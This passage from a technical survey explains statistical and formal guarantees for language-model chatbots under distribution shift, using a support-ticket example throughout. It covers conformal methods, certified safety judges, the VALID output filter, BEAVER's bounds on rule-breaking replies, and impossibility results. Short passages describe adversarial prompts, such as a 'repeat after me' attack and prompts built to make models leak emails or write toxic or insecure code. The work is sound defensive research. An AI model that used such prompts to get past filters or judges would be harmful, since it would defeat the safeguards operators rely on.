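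1. Use a domain classifier to compute an interval for every density ratio, such that all the intervals are right with 95% confidence. Take the midpoints as weights.
2. Keep each labelled example with a probability equal to its weight divided by b, where b is at least as large as every weight. The examples that remain resemble a sample from the new distribution.
3. From these examples, compute a lower bound on the share of replies whose loss is below each possible level, again with 95% confidence.
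4. Subtract ε/(1 − ε) from that share, where ε is the width of the widest interval.
5. Convert the result into a bound on the chosen measure, such as the median loss or the average loss among the worst 10% of replies.

In the ticket example, b is 4, so step 2 keeps every technical ticket and one in six billing tickets. That leaves about 150 billing and 100 technical tickets, which is the right 60/40 mix. These 250 tickets are half the effective sample size of direct weighting, but any bound designed for ordinary samples applies to them.

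The correction in step 4 is large. If step 3 shows that at least 95% of replies have an acceptable loss and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed share drops by 11.1 points to 83.9%. Even for an ε of 0.1, the company must know that the technical weight lies between, say, 3.95 and 4.05. At an ε of 0.5, the correction is 100 points and no guarantee remains. The intervals also depend on the assumption that both densities vary smoothly, with a constant that the user must supply.

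Zollo and colleagues tested this on a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters. They had toxicity scores for replies to 40,000 ordinary prompts, and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The bound computed from the ordinary prompts capped median toxicity at 0.00078, but it failed on the hostile prompts, where the measured median was 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was nearly 19 times the measured value. It was still low enough to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1, although a bound on the median places no limit on the more toxic half of the replies.

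The guarantee covers only covariate shift, and the unlabelled prompts must be representative of future prompts. Zollo and colleagues doubt that useful bounds are possible for an arbitrary shift without data from the new distribution. C-RAG needs no such data only because it is given a limit on the Hellinger distance between the original and new distributions.

### Weights from the meaning of a prompt

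Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) take a less cautious approach in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They argue that estimating density ratios from raw text is infeasible, and that the ratios are often so uneven that weighted conformal prediction returns every possible answer. Their method, DS-CP, converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. It then trains a domain classifier on the embeddings and uses the resulting ratios to weight the calibration scores.

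In weighted conformal prediction, the new prompt's own weight appears in the denominator, and a very large weight there makes the answer vacuous. DS-CP's main change is to replace that weight with a regularizer, a fixed number λ that defaults to the largest weight of any calibration prompt. Because λ is fixed, all prompts in a batch share one threshold. For the 60/40 mix, λ is 4, which is only 4/1,004 = 0.4% of the total weight.

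Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models from nine families and a target coverage of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs below 90%, but its answer sets were modestly larger. Most of the gains came on pairs where standard coverage had been too low, so the method did more than enlarge every set equally. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions are an easy case because the possible answers are known in advance.

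The theorem behind the method guarantees less than the chosen coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[ πᵢ × TVᵢ ].

Here πᵢ is the share of the total weight that falls on calibration example i. TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution with example i's score and the new prompt's score swapped. The company can compute πᵢ but not TVᵢ, because the new prompt's score depends on its right answer, which nobody has labelled. Lin and colleagues also offer a bound that replaces each TVᵢ with a constant L times the distance between two embeddings. The company can measure the distances, but L describes how quickly the scores change with meaning, and estimating it for the new domain would also require labels. This bound also assumes that prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores before and after the shift, which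 excludes concept shift. So the company can use the theorem to understand when coverage should be good, but not to get a number it can rely on.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose that the weights for the 60/40 mix are exactly right, that each text determines its queue, and that the scores of the two queues never overlap. The sum is then about 48 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only 47% coverage for a 95% target. Yet Tibshirani and colleagues' proof shows that the true coverage is at least 95%, because no new ticket has a weight above 4 and a larger number in the denominator can only raise the threshold.

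The regularizer causes problems on new topics. Lin and colleagues write that DS-CP becomes more conservative when all the calibration weights are low. With the default λ, this is true only if the weights are uneven, because multiplying every weight by the same number also multiplies λ by that number and leaves the threshold unchanged.

Suppose marketplace disputes make up 10% of the traffic, none appears in the calibration set, and nothing else has changed. Every old ticket then has a weight of 0.9, so λ is also 0.9 and the threshold is the same as in standard conformal prediction. If the model gets every dispute wrong, coverage falls from 95% to about 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. With a single dispute in the calibration set, λ would be 100, and *every* ticket would get both queues. In practice, estimated weights are less extreme than these exact ones, but a company that uses DS-CP should still check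 separately for tickets unlike any it has labelled.

### Certificates for models that judge other models

Conformal methods set a threshold on a model that has already been trained. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges instead use the same labelled examples for both training and the guarantee. They bound the judge's error rate and its Brier risk, which is the mean squared difference between the probability the judge gives and the correct label, 0 or 1. The Brier bound matters to operators who block a reply only when the judge's probability of harm exceeds a set level.

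Reusing the training data would normally make the error look too low, since a judge can memorize its examples. The PAC-Bayes penalty for the length of the fine-tuning's code corrects for this. A short code leaves few adjustments that the training could have selected, and so little room for memorizing. With 95% confidence, the true error r satisfies

kl(r̂, r) ≤ [ K ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05) ] / n,

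where r̂ is the error on the n training examples, K is the length of the code in bits, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The certificate is the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

For an 8-billion-parameter judge, Lamb and colleagues reduced the adjustment to as little as 80 bits, the length of ten typed characters. Bookkeeping brings K to just under 100. If such a judge has a training error of 17%, the certificate is about 37% with 792 examples and about 18% with 300,000. Their results for five judges follow the same pattern:

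| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (attempts to bypass safety training) | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The PAC-Bayes certificates are tight on the two large benchmarks and loose on the two small ones. An ordinary bound computed from held-out examples was tighter on the small benchmarks once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the data, and on Aegis once they set aside about 1%. The PAC-Bayes certificate has the advantage that every label can be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce.

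Each certificate covers a single distribution, which may include hostile prompts, as Egida does. That distribution also depends on the model that writes the responses, so changing that model can invalidate the certificate even if the users and judge stay the same. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of plainly worded replies and 40% of evasive ones. If 5% of replies are evasive, its overall error rate is 6.75%. A new version of the model, or a decoding setting that makes its output more varied, might raise the evasive share to 30% and the error rate to 15.5%. A new system prompt or a new mix of user prompts can have the same effect. The proof has no term for these changes, so each one requires a new calculation.

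That calculation can be simpler than the original one because the judge is fixed before anyone draws the new sample. The judge can't have memorized the new examples, so the penalty for code length is unnecessary. With 792 new labelled pairs and an error of 17%, the held-out version of the inequality certifies an error of at most about 20%, compared with 37% for the original method. The drawback is that staff must produce new labels after every change to the generator.

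## Computed bounds on what a model can output

The guarantees so far all depend on what customers send. Another approach is to prove limits on what the model can write, whatever the prompt. This is useful if the company also has a language model draft replies to customers, because that model could give tax advice, insult someone or reveal another customer's address. It is pointless for a sorter with two possible answers, since both are allowed.

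### A guide that never sees the prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose a filter called VALID. It compares the large model, L, with a guide, G, a much smaller language model trained only on text from the intended domain, such as past support replies. L(y | x) is the probability that the large model gives reply y to prompt x. G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y without seeing a prompt. For a reply y of N tokens, VALID works as follows.

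1. Draw a reply y from the large model.
2. Compute log₂ of the ratio L(y | x) / G(y).
3. If the result is at most kN, where k is a threshold set in advance, send the reply.
4. Otherwise discard the reply and draw again. After T failed draws, decline to answer.

The threshold grows with N because the gap between the two models builds up token by token. For every prompt x, this procedure guarantees that

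probability of sending y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, VALID never sends it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y) by the definition of the test. Each draw produces y with at most that probability, and there are at most T draws, so the probability of sending y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound contains neither the prompt nor L, so it stays the same under any attack or drift in the tickets, and even if the company replaces the large model with another that uses the same tokens.

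Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with constant probabilities. Suppose the large model gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The ratio per token is 2 for the on-topic reply and 10 for the off-topic one. With k = 2, VALID allows an average ratio of up to 4, so it sends the on-topic reply and discards the other. For an off-topic reply of 20 tokens with T = 1, the bound on its probability is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

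If an attacker writes "repeat after me", followed by the off-topic reply, the large model becomes almost certain to produce it. The ratio rises to nearly 100 per token, and VALID still discards the reply. For VALID to accept the reply, the attacker would need a prompt that lowers its average probability to at most 0.04 per token.

### One reply at a time

The bound applies to each reply separately, but the same tax advice can be worded in countless ways. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic replies of N tokens gives 2^(kN) × T times the probability that the guide writes an off-topic reply of that length. For 20 tokens and k = 2, the factor 2^(kN) is about 1.1 trillion. To keep the total below 1%, the guide would have to go off topic less than once in 100 trillion attempts, which is too rare to check by sampling.

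Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable. They instead report the largest bound on any single reply in a test set of off-topic replies, which is much weaker than a limit on the probability of any off-topic reply. The bounds are also weak for very short replies, because even a guide trained only on support tickets will often produce "No". In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues therefore concentrated on responses of at least 10 tokens.

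The tests of VALID covered Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. For the medical questions, the large model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset. The off-topic answers came from SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, with its medical categories removed. When k was set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in each of the three domains.

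Tighter bounds make VALID reject more good answers. Pushing every bound in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, Emde and colleagues counted a question as answered only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% when the largest bound was 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% when it was 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five draws roughly halved the false rejections for k above 2 and raised the bounds only fivefold.

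### Every likely reply to one prompt

VALID limits how often a model can send a particular text. A company may care more about whether replies break a rule, such as never including another customer's email address. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model follows such a rule on a single prompt. The rule must be a deterministic program that reads a finished reply and returns pass or fail.

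BEAVER builds a tree of possible continuations. In Wadhwa and colleagues' toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. One run of the model gives the probability of each first word: 60% for "ls", 15% for "echo", 12% for "rm" (the delete command) and 13% for everything else. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished branch. After eight runs, it has found three complete commands that pass, with a total probability of 58%, and one that fails, with a probability of 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved. The probability of a passing reply is therefore between 58%, if everything unresolved fails, and 91%, if it all passes.

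These bounds involve no sampling error, and they are valid at every step because extending a branch only divides its probability among its continuations. BEAVER stops when every unresolved branch has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses, or when it runs out of budget. To reach that tolerance, any method that builds the tree one branch at a time must extend every unresolved branch with a probability above ε. BEAVER extends only those branches, so no such method can reach the tolerance in fewer runs.

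Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt "risky" if the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time, "safe" if it would not, and "open" if the bounds didn't determine which. The table gives average costs across the five models, and the last column gives the range of their results.

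| Rule | Longest reply | Model runs per prompt | Time per prompt | Share of prompts proved risky, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal no email address from a leaked set | 16 tokens | 19 | 3.5 seconds | at least 43–48% |
| Write no insecure C or C++ code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 133 seconds | at least 27–46% |
| Write nothing toxic | 32 tokens | 538 | 123 seconds | at least 14–90% |

BEAVER checked 32 prompts at a time and finished all 300 prompts for a task in under 25 minutes on one data-centre GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model. It proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxicity, and 1.2 times as many for insecure code, as a verifier that draws random replies and adds up their probabilities, and it used fewer model runs.

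Proving that a prompt is safe is harder when good replies vary a lot. A polite refusal can be worded in so many ways that the probability of each wording may fall below ε, leaving it unresolved. For Qwen3-4B, 104 of the 300 toxicity prompts and 143 of the 300 code prompts remained unresolved. Reducing ε tenfold takes five to seven times as many runs, and most support replies are much longer than 32 tokens. For models that reason before answering, BEAVER's bounds cover only the answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning. With a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, nine of ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

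Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree, but only for harmful replies. They choose branches partly by how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with harmful text. This direction is only a heuristic, but the probabilities of the harmful replies found by the search still add up to a valid lower bound on the probability of harm.

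For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply, which put the probability of harm between 0 and 5.2% with 95% confidence. With the same budget, Nazeri and colleagues proved that the probability was at least 1 in 2.4 million. Their result proves that the model can produce a harmful reply to that prompt, but not that such replies are rare. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and tested it on two models and two tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination. It proved 51 of the 200 cases risky, compared with 92 for BEAVER, and its design doesn't allow it to prove any case safe.

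### From one prompt to a population

To draw conclusions about a fixed population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues run BEAVER on 300 drawn from it at random. From the number of risky prompts, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a share estimated from yes-or-no observations. On the email task, 153 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts were risky, so at least 45% of the population is risky, with 95% confidence. Open prompts count as not risky, which can only lower the estimate, so the lower limit is valid but the upper end of the interval doesn't limit the true share of risky prompts.

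A support company would want the opposite statement, so it should count safe prompts. If it drew 300 tickets and BEAVER proved all of them safe, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 98.8% of the tickets in that population are safe. The model may still break the rule up to 10% of the time on each safe ticket, so the average risk could be as high as 11.1%.

The company could get a better limit on the average risk with much less computation. If it drew one reply to each of the 300 tickets and found no violation, the average risk would be below 1.2%. BEAVER adds information about how the risk is spread across tickets. An average of 1% could mean that every ticket carries a 1% risk, or that one ticket in a hundred triggers a violation every time.

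Both calculations require a clear definition of the population. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing one. The user describes the building blocks of prompts as a graph, and the program picks parts of the graph at random, with weights the user chooses, and turns them into prompts. In one specification, the nodes are questions, links join related questions, and a random path through three of them becomes a conversation. Lumos sends independently drawn prompts to the model, uses a judge program to assess the outputs, and computes a confidence interval. It can also call BEAVER to check each prompt.

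Using BEAVER in this way, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts. They also tested Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, on driving scenes. Its chance of a safe response was at most 10% for right turns in the rain.

The company could use Lumos to prepare for drift. It could write one specification with 90% billing tickets, another with 60% and a third that includes marketplace disputes, then certify the model on each before the real mix of tickets changes. If a program can judge the replies, staff wouldn't need to label any. But each guarantee would cover only the tickets that its specification generates, and real customers may write differently.

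### Which bounds survive new tickets

These guarantees have three different scopes, and the scope determines what a change in the tickets does to them.

| Guarantee | Prompts covered | After the tickets change |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Every prompt | Holds for all tickets, old and new |
| BEAVER on one prompt; Nazeri and colleagues' bounds | The exact prompt tested | Holds for that prompt but covers no other |
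| BEAVER on a random sample; Lumos | A specified population | Holds for that population but not for the new one |

A bound for one exact prompt is the most fragile in practice. If BEAVER proves that replies to "I was charged twice" are safe, the proof doesn't extend to "I was charged twcie". A certified radius of two edits would cover that typo. Population guarantees have the same weakness as the sampling-based risk control in the previous section. Separate bounds for each type of ticket can cover changes in the proportions of those types, but a new type needs a new sample.

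BEAVER's bounds also apply only to one set of model weights and one way of sampling replies, here directly from the model's probabilities. Changing either requires a new calculation.

### What VALID rejects when the domain changes

VALID's bound avoids all these problems, but VALID discards more good replies as drift grows. Suppose the company opens its marketplace and the large model writes a good reply to a dispute between a buyer and a seller. The guide's training data contains no text about sellers. If the guide assigns the reply a probability of 0.02 per token, compared with 0.1 from the large model, the ratio is 5 and VALID discards the reply. The bound still holds, but customers with disputes get no answer.

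Emde and colleagues saw something similar within medicine when they applied the PubMedQA-trained guide to MMLU-Med, a selection of multiple-choice questions on medicine and related sciences. At a setting that made a typical off-topic answer about 10²⁰ times less likely, the MMLU-Med score was 37%, while the PubMedQA score was still 70% at a slightly stricter setting. Loosening the filter to a factor of 10⁵ raised the MMLU-Med score to 65%. Llama's own choices were the same at both settings, so VALID's rejections alone account for the 28-point difference. The guide assigned most MMLU-Med answers probabilities similar to those of PubMedQA answers, but many were nearly as improbable as the off-topic ones.

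The company could loosen the threshold. Raising k from 2 to 2.5 would allow an average ratio of 5.7, enough to let the dispute reply through, but it would also make the bound for every 20-token reply about 1,000 times weaker. Alternatively, the company could retrain the guide on replies to disputes, which would change G(y) and therefore the bound for every possible reply. Emde and colleagues expect that training on MMLU-style questions would help, but they didn't try it. A company with a new product would first have to collect approved replies about it.

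Some good replies fail even without drift, because the guide doesn't receive the customer's message. Suppose a 20-token reply repeats a ten-digit invoice number from that message, with one token per digit. The large model gives each correct digit a probability near 1, while the guide gives it about 0.1. The digits add about 33 to the logarithm of the ratio. If the other ten tokens add 1 each, the total is 43, which is above the limit of 40 for k = 2.

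Because the guide receives only the reply and not the question, it can also let bad replies through. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is sensible if the user asked how often a tax report is due but terrible advice if they asked how often to shower. They add that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

Concept shift makes this worse. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a reply that promises 30 days is now wrong but still sounds like a support reply, so VALID has no basis for rejecting it. BEAVER could bound the probability of the right answer, but only with a program that recognizes that answer, and the program would have to change on the same day as the refund policy.

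## Proofs that some shifts cannot be certified

Every guarantee of accuracy on new tickets depends on an assumption about them, such as that edits are limited or that the right answers have not changed. Better proofs can weaken some of these assumptions, but researchers have proved that no method can eliminate them all.

### Two worlds with the same tickets

Suppose marketplace disputes make up 10% of the new traffic, and the company has thousands of them but no labels for them. Every dispute belongs in the billing queue in world A and in the technical queue in world B. The old tickets, their labels and the new texts are identical in both worlds.

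A method that has only these data must give the same results in both worlds. If the model sends a share e of disputes to the technical queue, its error on disputes is e in world A and 1 − e in world B. The two errors add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A certificate must hold in whichever world is real, so if the model sends 95% of disputes to billing, no valid bound on its dispute error can be below 95%, even if the company is in world A and the true error is 5%.

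Assuming covariate shift doesn't help. No dispute occurred at calibration, so neither world changes the right answer to an old text, and both satisfy the assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the problem remains even when the new examples closely resemble the old ones. In its construction, old examples lie at the odd points of a fine grid on a line, and new examples lie at the even points. A classifier with a single cut-off can barely tell old from new, because every new example has an old one next to it. Yet no example occurs in both groups, so the new ones could have either label. For every learning method and all sample sizes, some labelling of the new examples leads to an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

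A random sample of labelled disputes removes the obstacle. With 100 disputes in the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the dispute error that is 12.2 percentage points above the observed error, at 95% confidence. Since disputes are a tenth of the traffic, this margin adds only 1.2 points to the overall bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that having labels for some new examples can change the situation drastically.

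### The term that nobody can observe

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that shows exactly where the missing labels matter. For any model from a chosen class of classifiers,

error on new tickets ≤ error on old tickets + D + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling. D is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers in the class can differ between old and new tickets. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any one classifier in the class can achieve.

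The proof compares the model with that best classifier. On new tickets, the model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best classifier or where the best classifier is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than on old tickets, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and D gives the bound.

The company can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell old tickets from new ones. It can't estimate λ without labels, because λ includes an error on new tickets. If the class can treat disputes separately, λ may be near zero in both worlds, but D is then at least 10%, because two classifiers can agree on every old ticket and disagree on every dispute. If the class is too simple for that, D may be small, but λ can be small in one world and large in the other. The impossibility theorems confirm that neither a small D nor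 a small λ is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

The sampling allowance is also a problem, because for linear classifiers on 768-dimensional embeddings it is still about 60 percentage points with a million unlabelled tickets from each period. Finding the best classifier for telling old tickets from new ones is also intractable in general, and using a worse one underestimates D.

Some methods reduce D by training a network to represent old and new data alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* in which this succeeds and the model has low error on old data but still fails on new data. A company with labelled new tickets could use them to put an upper limit on λ, but it could also test its model on them directly, and would then have little need for the bound.

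### Reweighting without overlap

Density-ratio weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new ticket had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Disputes clearly violate this requirement, but overlap can also fail when many small changes add up.

Suppose each ticket is described by k independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a greeting, and each feature is present in 50% of old tickets and 60% of new ones. A ticket with all k features present then has weight 1.2^k. The average squared weight over old tickets is 1.04^k, so 1,000 labelled old tickets are about as informative as 1,000/1.04^k labelled new ones.

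| Features | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 676 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 141 |
| 100 | 83 million | 20 |

Researchers in causal inference face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated people. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) studies strict overlap, under which nobody's probability of treatment comes too close to 0 or 1. In several cases, as the number of recorded variables grows, strict overlap forces the difference between the two groups' means, averaged across the variables, towards zero. If tickets were described by very many features, strict overlap could then hold only if old and new tickets were almost the same on a typical feature.

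Recording less detail would restore overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more variables usually makes a comparison between groups more plausible but overlap less plausible. Similarly, if the company describes "charged twice" and "can't log in" only as "short complaint", it will have plenty of old short complaints. But the right queue for a short complaint will then depend on the mix of problems behind it, so covariate shift may no longer hold.

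Reweighting can also make a model much worse. In an example based on one from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, each ticket has a number between 0 and 1, and the model sends tickets below a cut-off to billing and the rest to technical. The old tickets are evenly spread over this range, and those between 0.7 and 0.9 belong in technical, while all others belong in billing. The best cut-off is 0.7, with an error of 10%. If all new tickets fall between 0.9 and 1, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, because old tickets in that range belong in billing. This reduces the error on new tickets from 100% to 0% if they also belong in billing, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they belong in technical.

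Overlap and covariate shift together rule out the bad outcome, because the old tickets then include the same texts with the right answers. Neither condition is enough alone. If the new texts lie between the old ones, as on the odd-and-even grid, both outcomes are possible even under covariate shift.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ 20-word tickets. In some settings, though, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are much cheaper.

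### Why a Wasserstein radius is usually chosen

The Wasserstein bounds need a radius, an upper limit on how far the tickets have moved on average. Gokavarapu and colleagues require the user either to set it by design or to supply an estimate with a stated confidence level. They add that the estimate's sampling error depends on the dimension of the data.

Two samples of long texts look far apart even when they come from the same distribution, because most long texts are unique. If new tickets are on average 12 edits away from the closest old one, the measured distance between the samples is at least 12. At a radius of 12, the guaranteed accuracy in the earlier calculation with 90% of words deleted is only 18%.

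Adding data reduces the distance to the nearest sample point slowly in high dimensions. Suppose points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The region within r of n sample points covers at most n(2r)^d of the cube. With a million sample points in 10 dimensions, at least half of the cube is therefore 0.117 or more from every sample point. In 768 dimensions, that distance rises to 0.49. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions and an impossible 2^768 times as many in 768.

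On average, the measured distance is at least as large as the true one, so using it as the radius tends to be cautious but often makes the bound vacuous. Even a perfect measurement on texts would be insufficient, because the distance in Kumar and colleagues' theorem is infinite if the label proportions change. Suppose the rest of the traffic keeps its 90/10 mix of billing and technical. The same dispute texts then give a finite distance if 90% of them belong in billing, which leaves the overall proportions unchanged, and an infinite distance if they all belong in technical.

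If the company knows what caused a shift, it can sometimes work out the missing radius, which is 50 word edits for the app's legal notice. It can also measure a narrower kind of difference. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that samples can't give accurate estimates of total variation or KL divergence without further assumptions. They use D because it counts only differences that matter to a limited class of classifiers. If the company can do neither, it has to choose a radius, and its certificate is conditional on that choice, as in "accuracy is at least 80% if tickets change by at most one edit on average".

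### Promising both accuracy and answers

A company can avoid some of these problems by passing unfamiliar tickets to staff. But a system that passes on almost everything saves little work, even if its few answers are accurate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore study two requirements together: the system must answer at least a share β of new queries, and at most a share α of those answers may be wrong. A method receives labelled old queries and unlabelled new ones, and must either certify that a confidence cut-off from a fixed list meets both requirements or refuse to certify any.

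Some promises are impossible to keep no matter how much data the company has. Suppose 60% of tickets are about billing, with an error of 2%, and 40% are technical, with an error of 20%. If the company can't separate easy technical tickets from hard ones, it can answer at most 72% of the traffic before the error exceeds 5%, so it can't promise to answer 80%. For targets just below 72%, the number of labels required grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving that distance requires four times as many labels.

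A large enough share of unfamiliar queries also makes certification impossible. Suppose the company promises to answer 60% of queries with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The system must then answer at least 54% of all queries correctly. Every answer to an unfamiliar query could be wrong, so the guarantee requires that those 54% all be familiar, which is impossible if more than 46% of queries are unfamiliar. In general, if the company promises to answer a share β of queries with at most a share α of the answers wrong, no guarantee is possible once the unfamiliar share exceeds 1 − (1 − α)β. The threshold is lower if the system also makes errors on familiar queries, and the limit no longer applies if labels are available for the unfamiliar ones.

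Liu and colleagues also prove, more surprisingly, that certification can be impossible even when overlap is complete and the method is given a cap on the density ratio. In their construction, part of the traffic consists of a huge number of narrow groups of texts, arranged in pairs. In each pair, the error is, say, 60% on one group and 40% on the other. After the shift, one group becomes 1.5 times as common and the other half as common. The average error across the pairs falls from 50% to 45% if the lower-error groups grow, and rises to 55% if the higher-error groups grow.

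With an error limit of 50% and a minimum answered share of 50%, the system can answer up to 75% of queries in the good case but only 43.75% in the bad one, which is below the minimum. The company can learn which groups are riskier from labelled old queries and which have grown from unlabelled new ones. To connect these facts, it needs old and new queries from the same pair, which it almost never gets when there are enough pairs. Whatever the sample sizes, a method with a false-certificate rate of at most 12.5% must refuse at least half the time in some good case. The theorem covers these particular limits and any cap of 2 or more.

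Certification is possible again if the exact density ratios are known, or if the queries can be divided into groups, fixed before anyone looks at the data, within which the ratio is constant. With such groups, the method has only a few ratios to estimate. For each cut-off, it scores a wrong answer as 1 − α, a right answer as −α and an unanswered query as 0, then averages the scores after multiplying each by its query's weight. A negative average means that the share of answers that are wrong is below α. The method adds a margin for errors in the data and the weights, and uses unlabelled new queries to check what share of queries the model answers.

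If the ratio varies within a group, a certificate may be false, and the problem cannot be detected from unlabelled texts. A synthetic test in which the ratio varied within groups produced false certificates.

Liu and colleagues audited the methods on a grid of 1,024 synthetic settings, or cells, with at least 1,000 runs in each. The last column counts the settings where the violation rate was significantly too high.

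| Method | Settings certified | Settings with excessive violations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Ratios estimated for fixed groups | 8 | 0 |
| DRO, guarding against every ratio under the cap | 0 | 0 |
| No check on the share answered | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates used without a formal guarantee | 1,024 | 662 |

The two formal methods, in the first two rows, had no violations. Weighted conformal prediction did badly because its theorem guarantees an average over all queries but nothing about the share answered. The DRO method produced no false certificates only because it never issued any.

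Estimating the ratios takes a lot of data, as the 8 settings show. In one case, the method certified every run with 16,384 examples when it had the exact ratios, but needed 1,048,576 when it had to estimate them. With about a million examples, the method with estimated ratios certified every run with 4 groups, 72% of runs with 8 groups and none with 16. In a separate test with 4 groups and plenty of data, it issued 16,297 certificates, all of them true.

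To test the method on real text, Liu and colleagues calibrated it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, which asks about news stories. The target was to answer 60% of questions with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method did not certify this target in any of the 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B or the 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels examined afterwards suggested that Llama could answer only 5.0% of the questions at that error rate, and DeepSeek 20.9%. Even with 20% of answers wrong, DeepSeek reached only 52.5%.

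The refusals were therefore justified, although a method that needs so much data might also have refused a promise that could be kept. Estimates without a formal guarantee produced a certificate in 99.9% of the Llama runs, and every one was false, with an actual error of 27.8%. More data probably would not have made the promise achievable. The operator would have needed a better model or a less demanding target.

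### How hard exact verification is

Even with complete data, certification can require too much computation. An exact verifier decides whether any input in a stated set makes a network break a rule. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof that this type of problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

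*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, is coNP-hard for equally small networks. Many deployed language models round numbers to a few bits to save memory, but this doesn't make verification easier in general. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least NP-hard, when the rules are stated in terms of individual bits.

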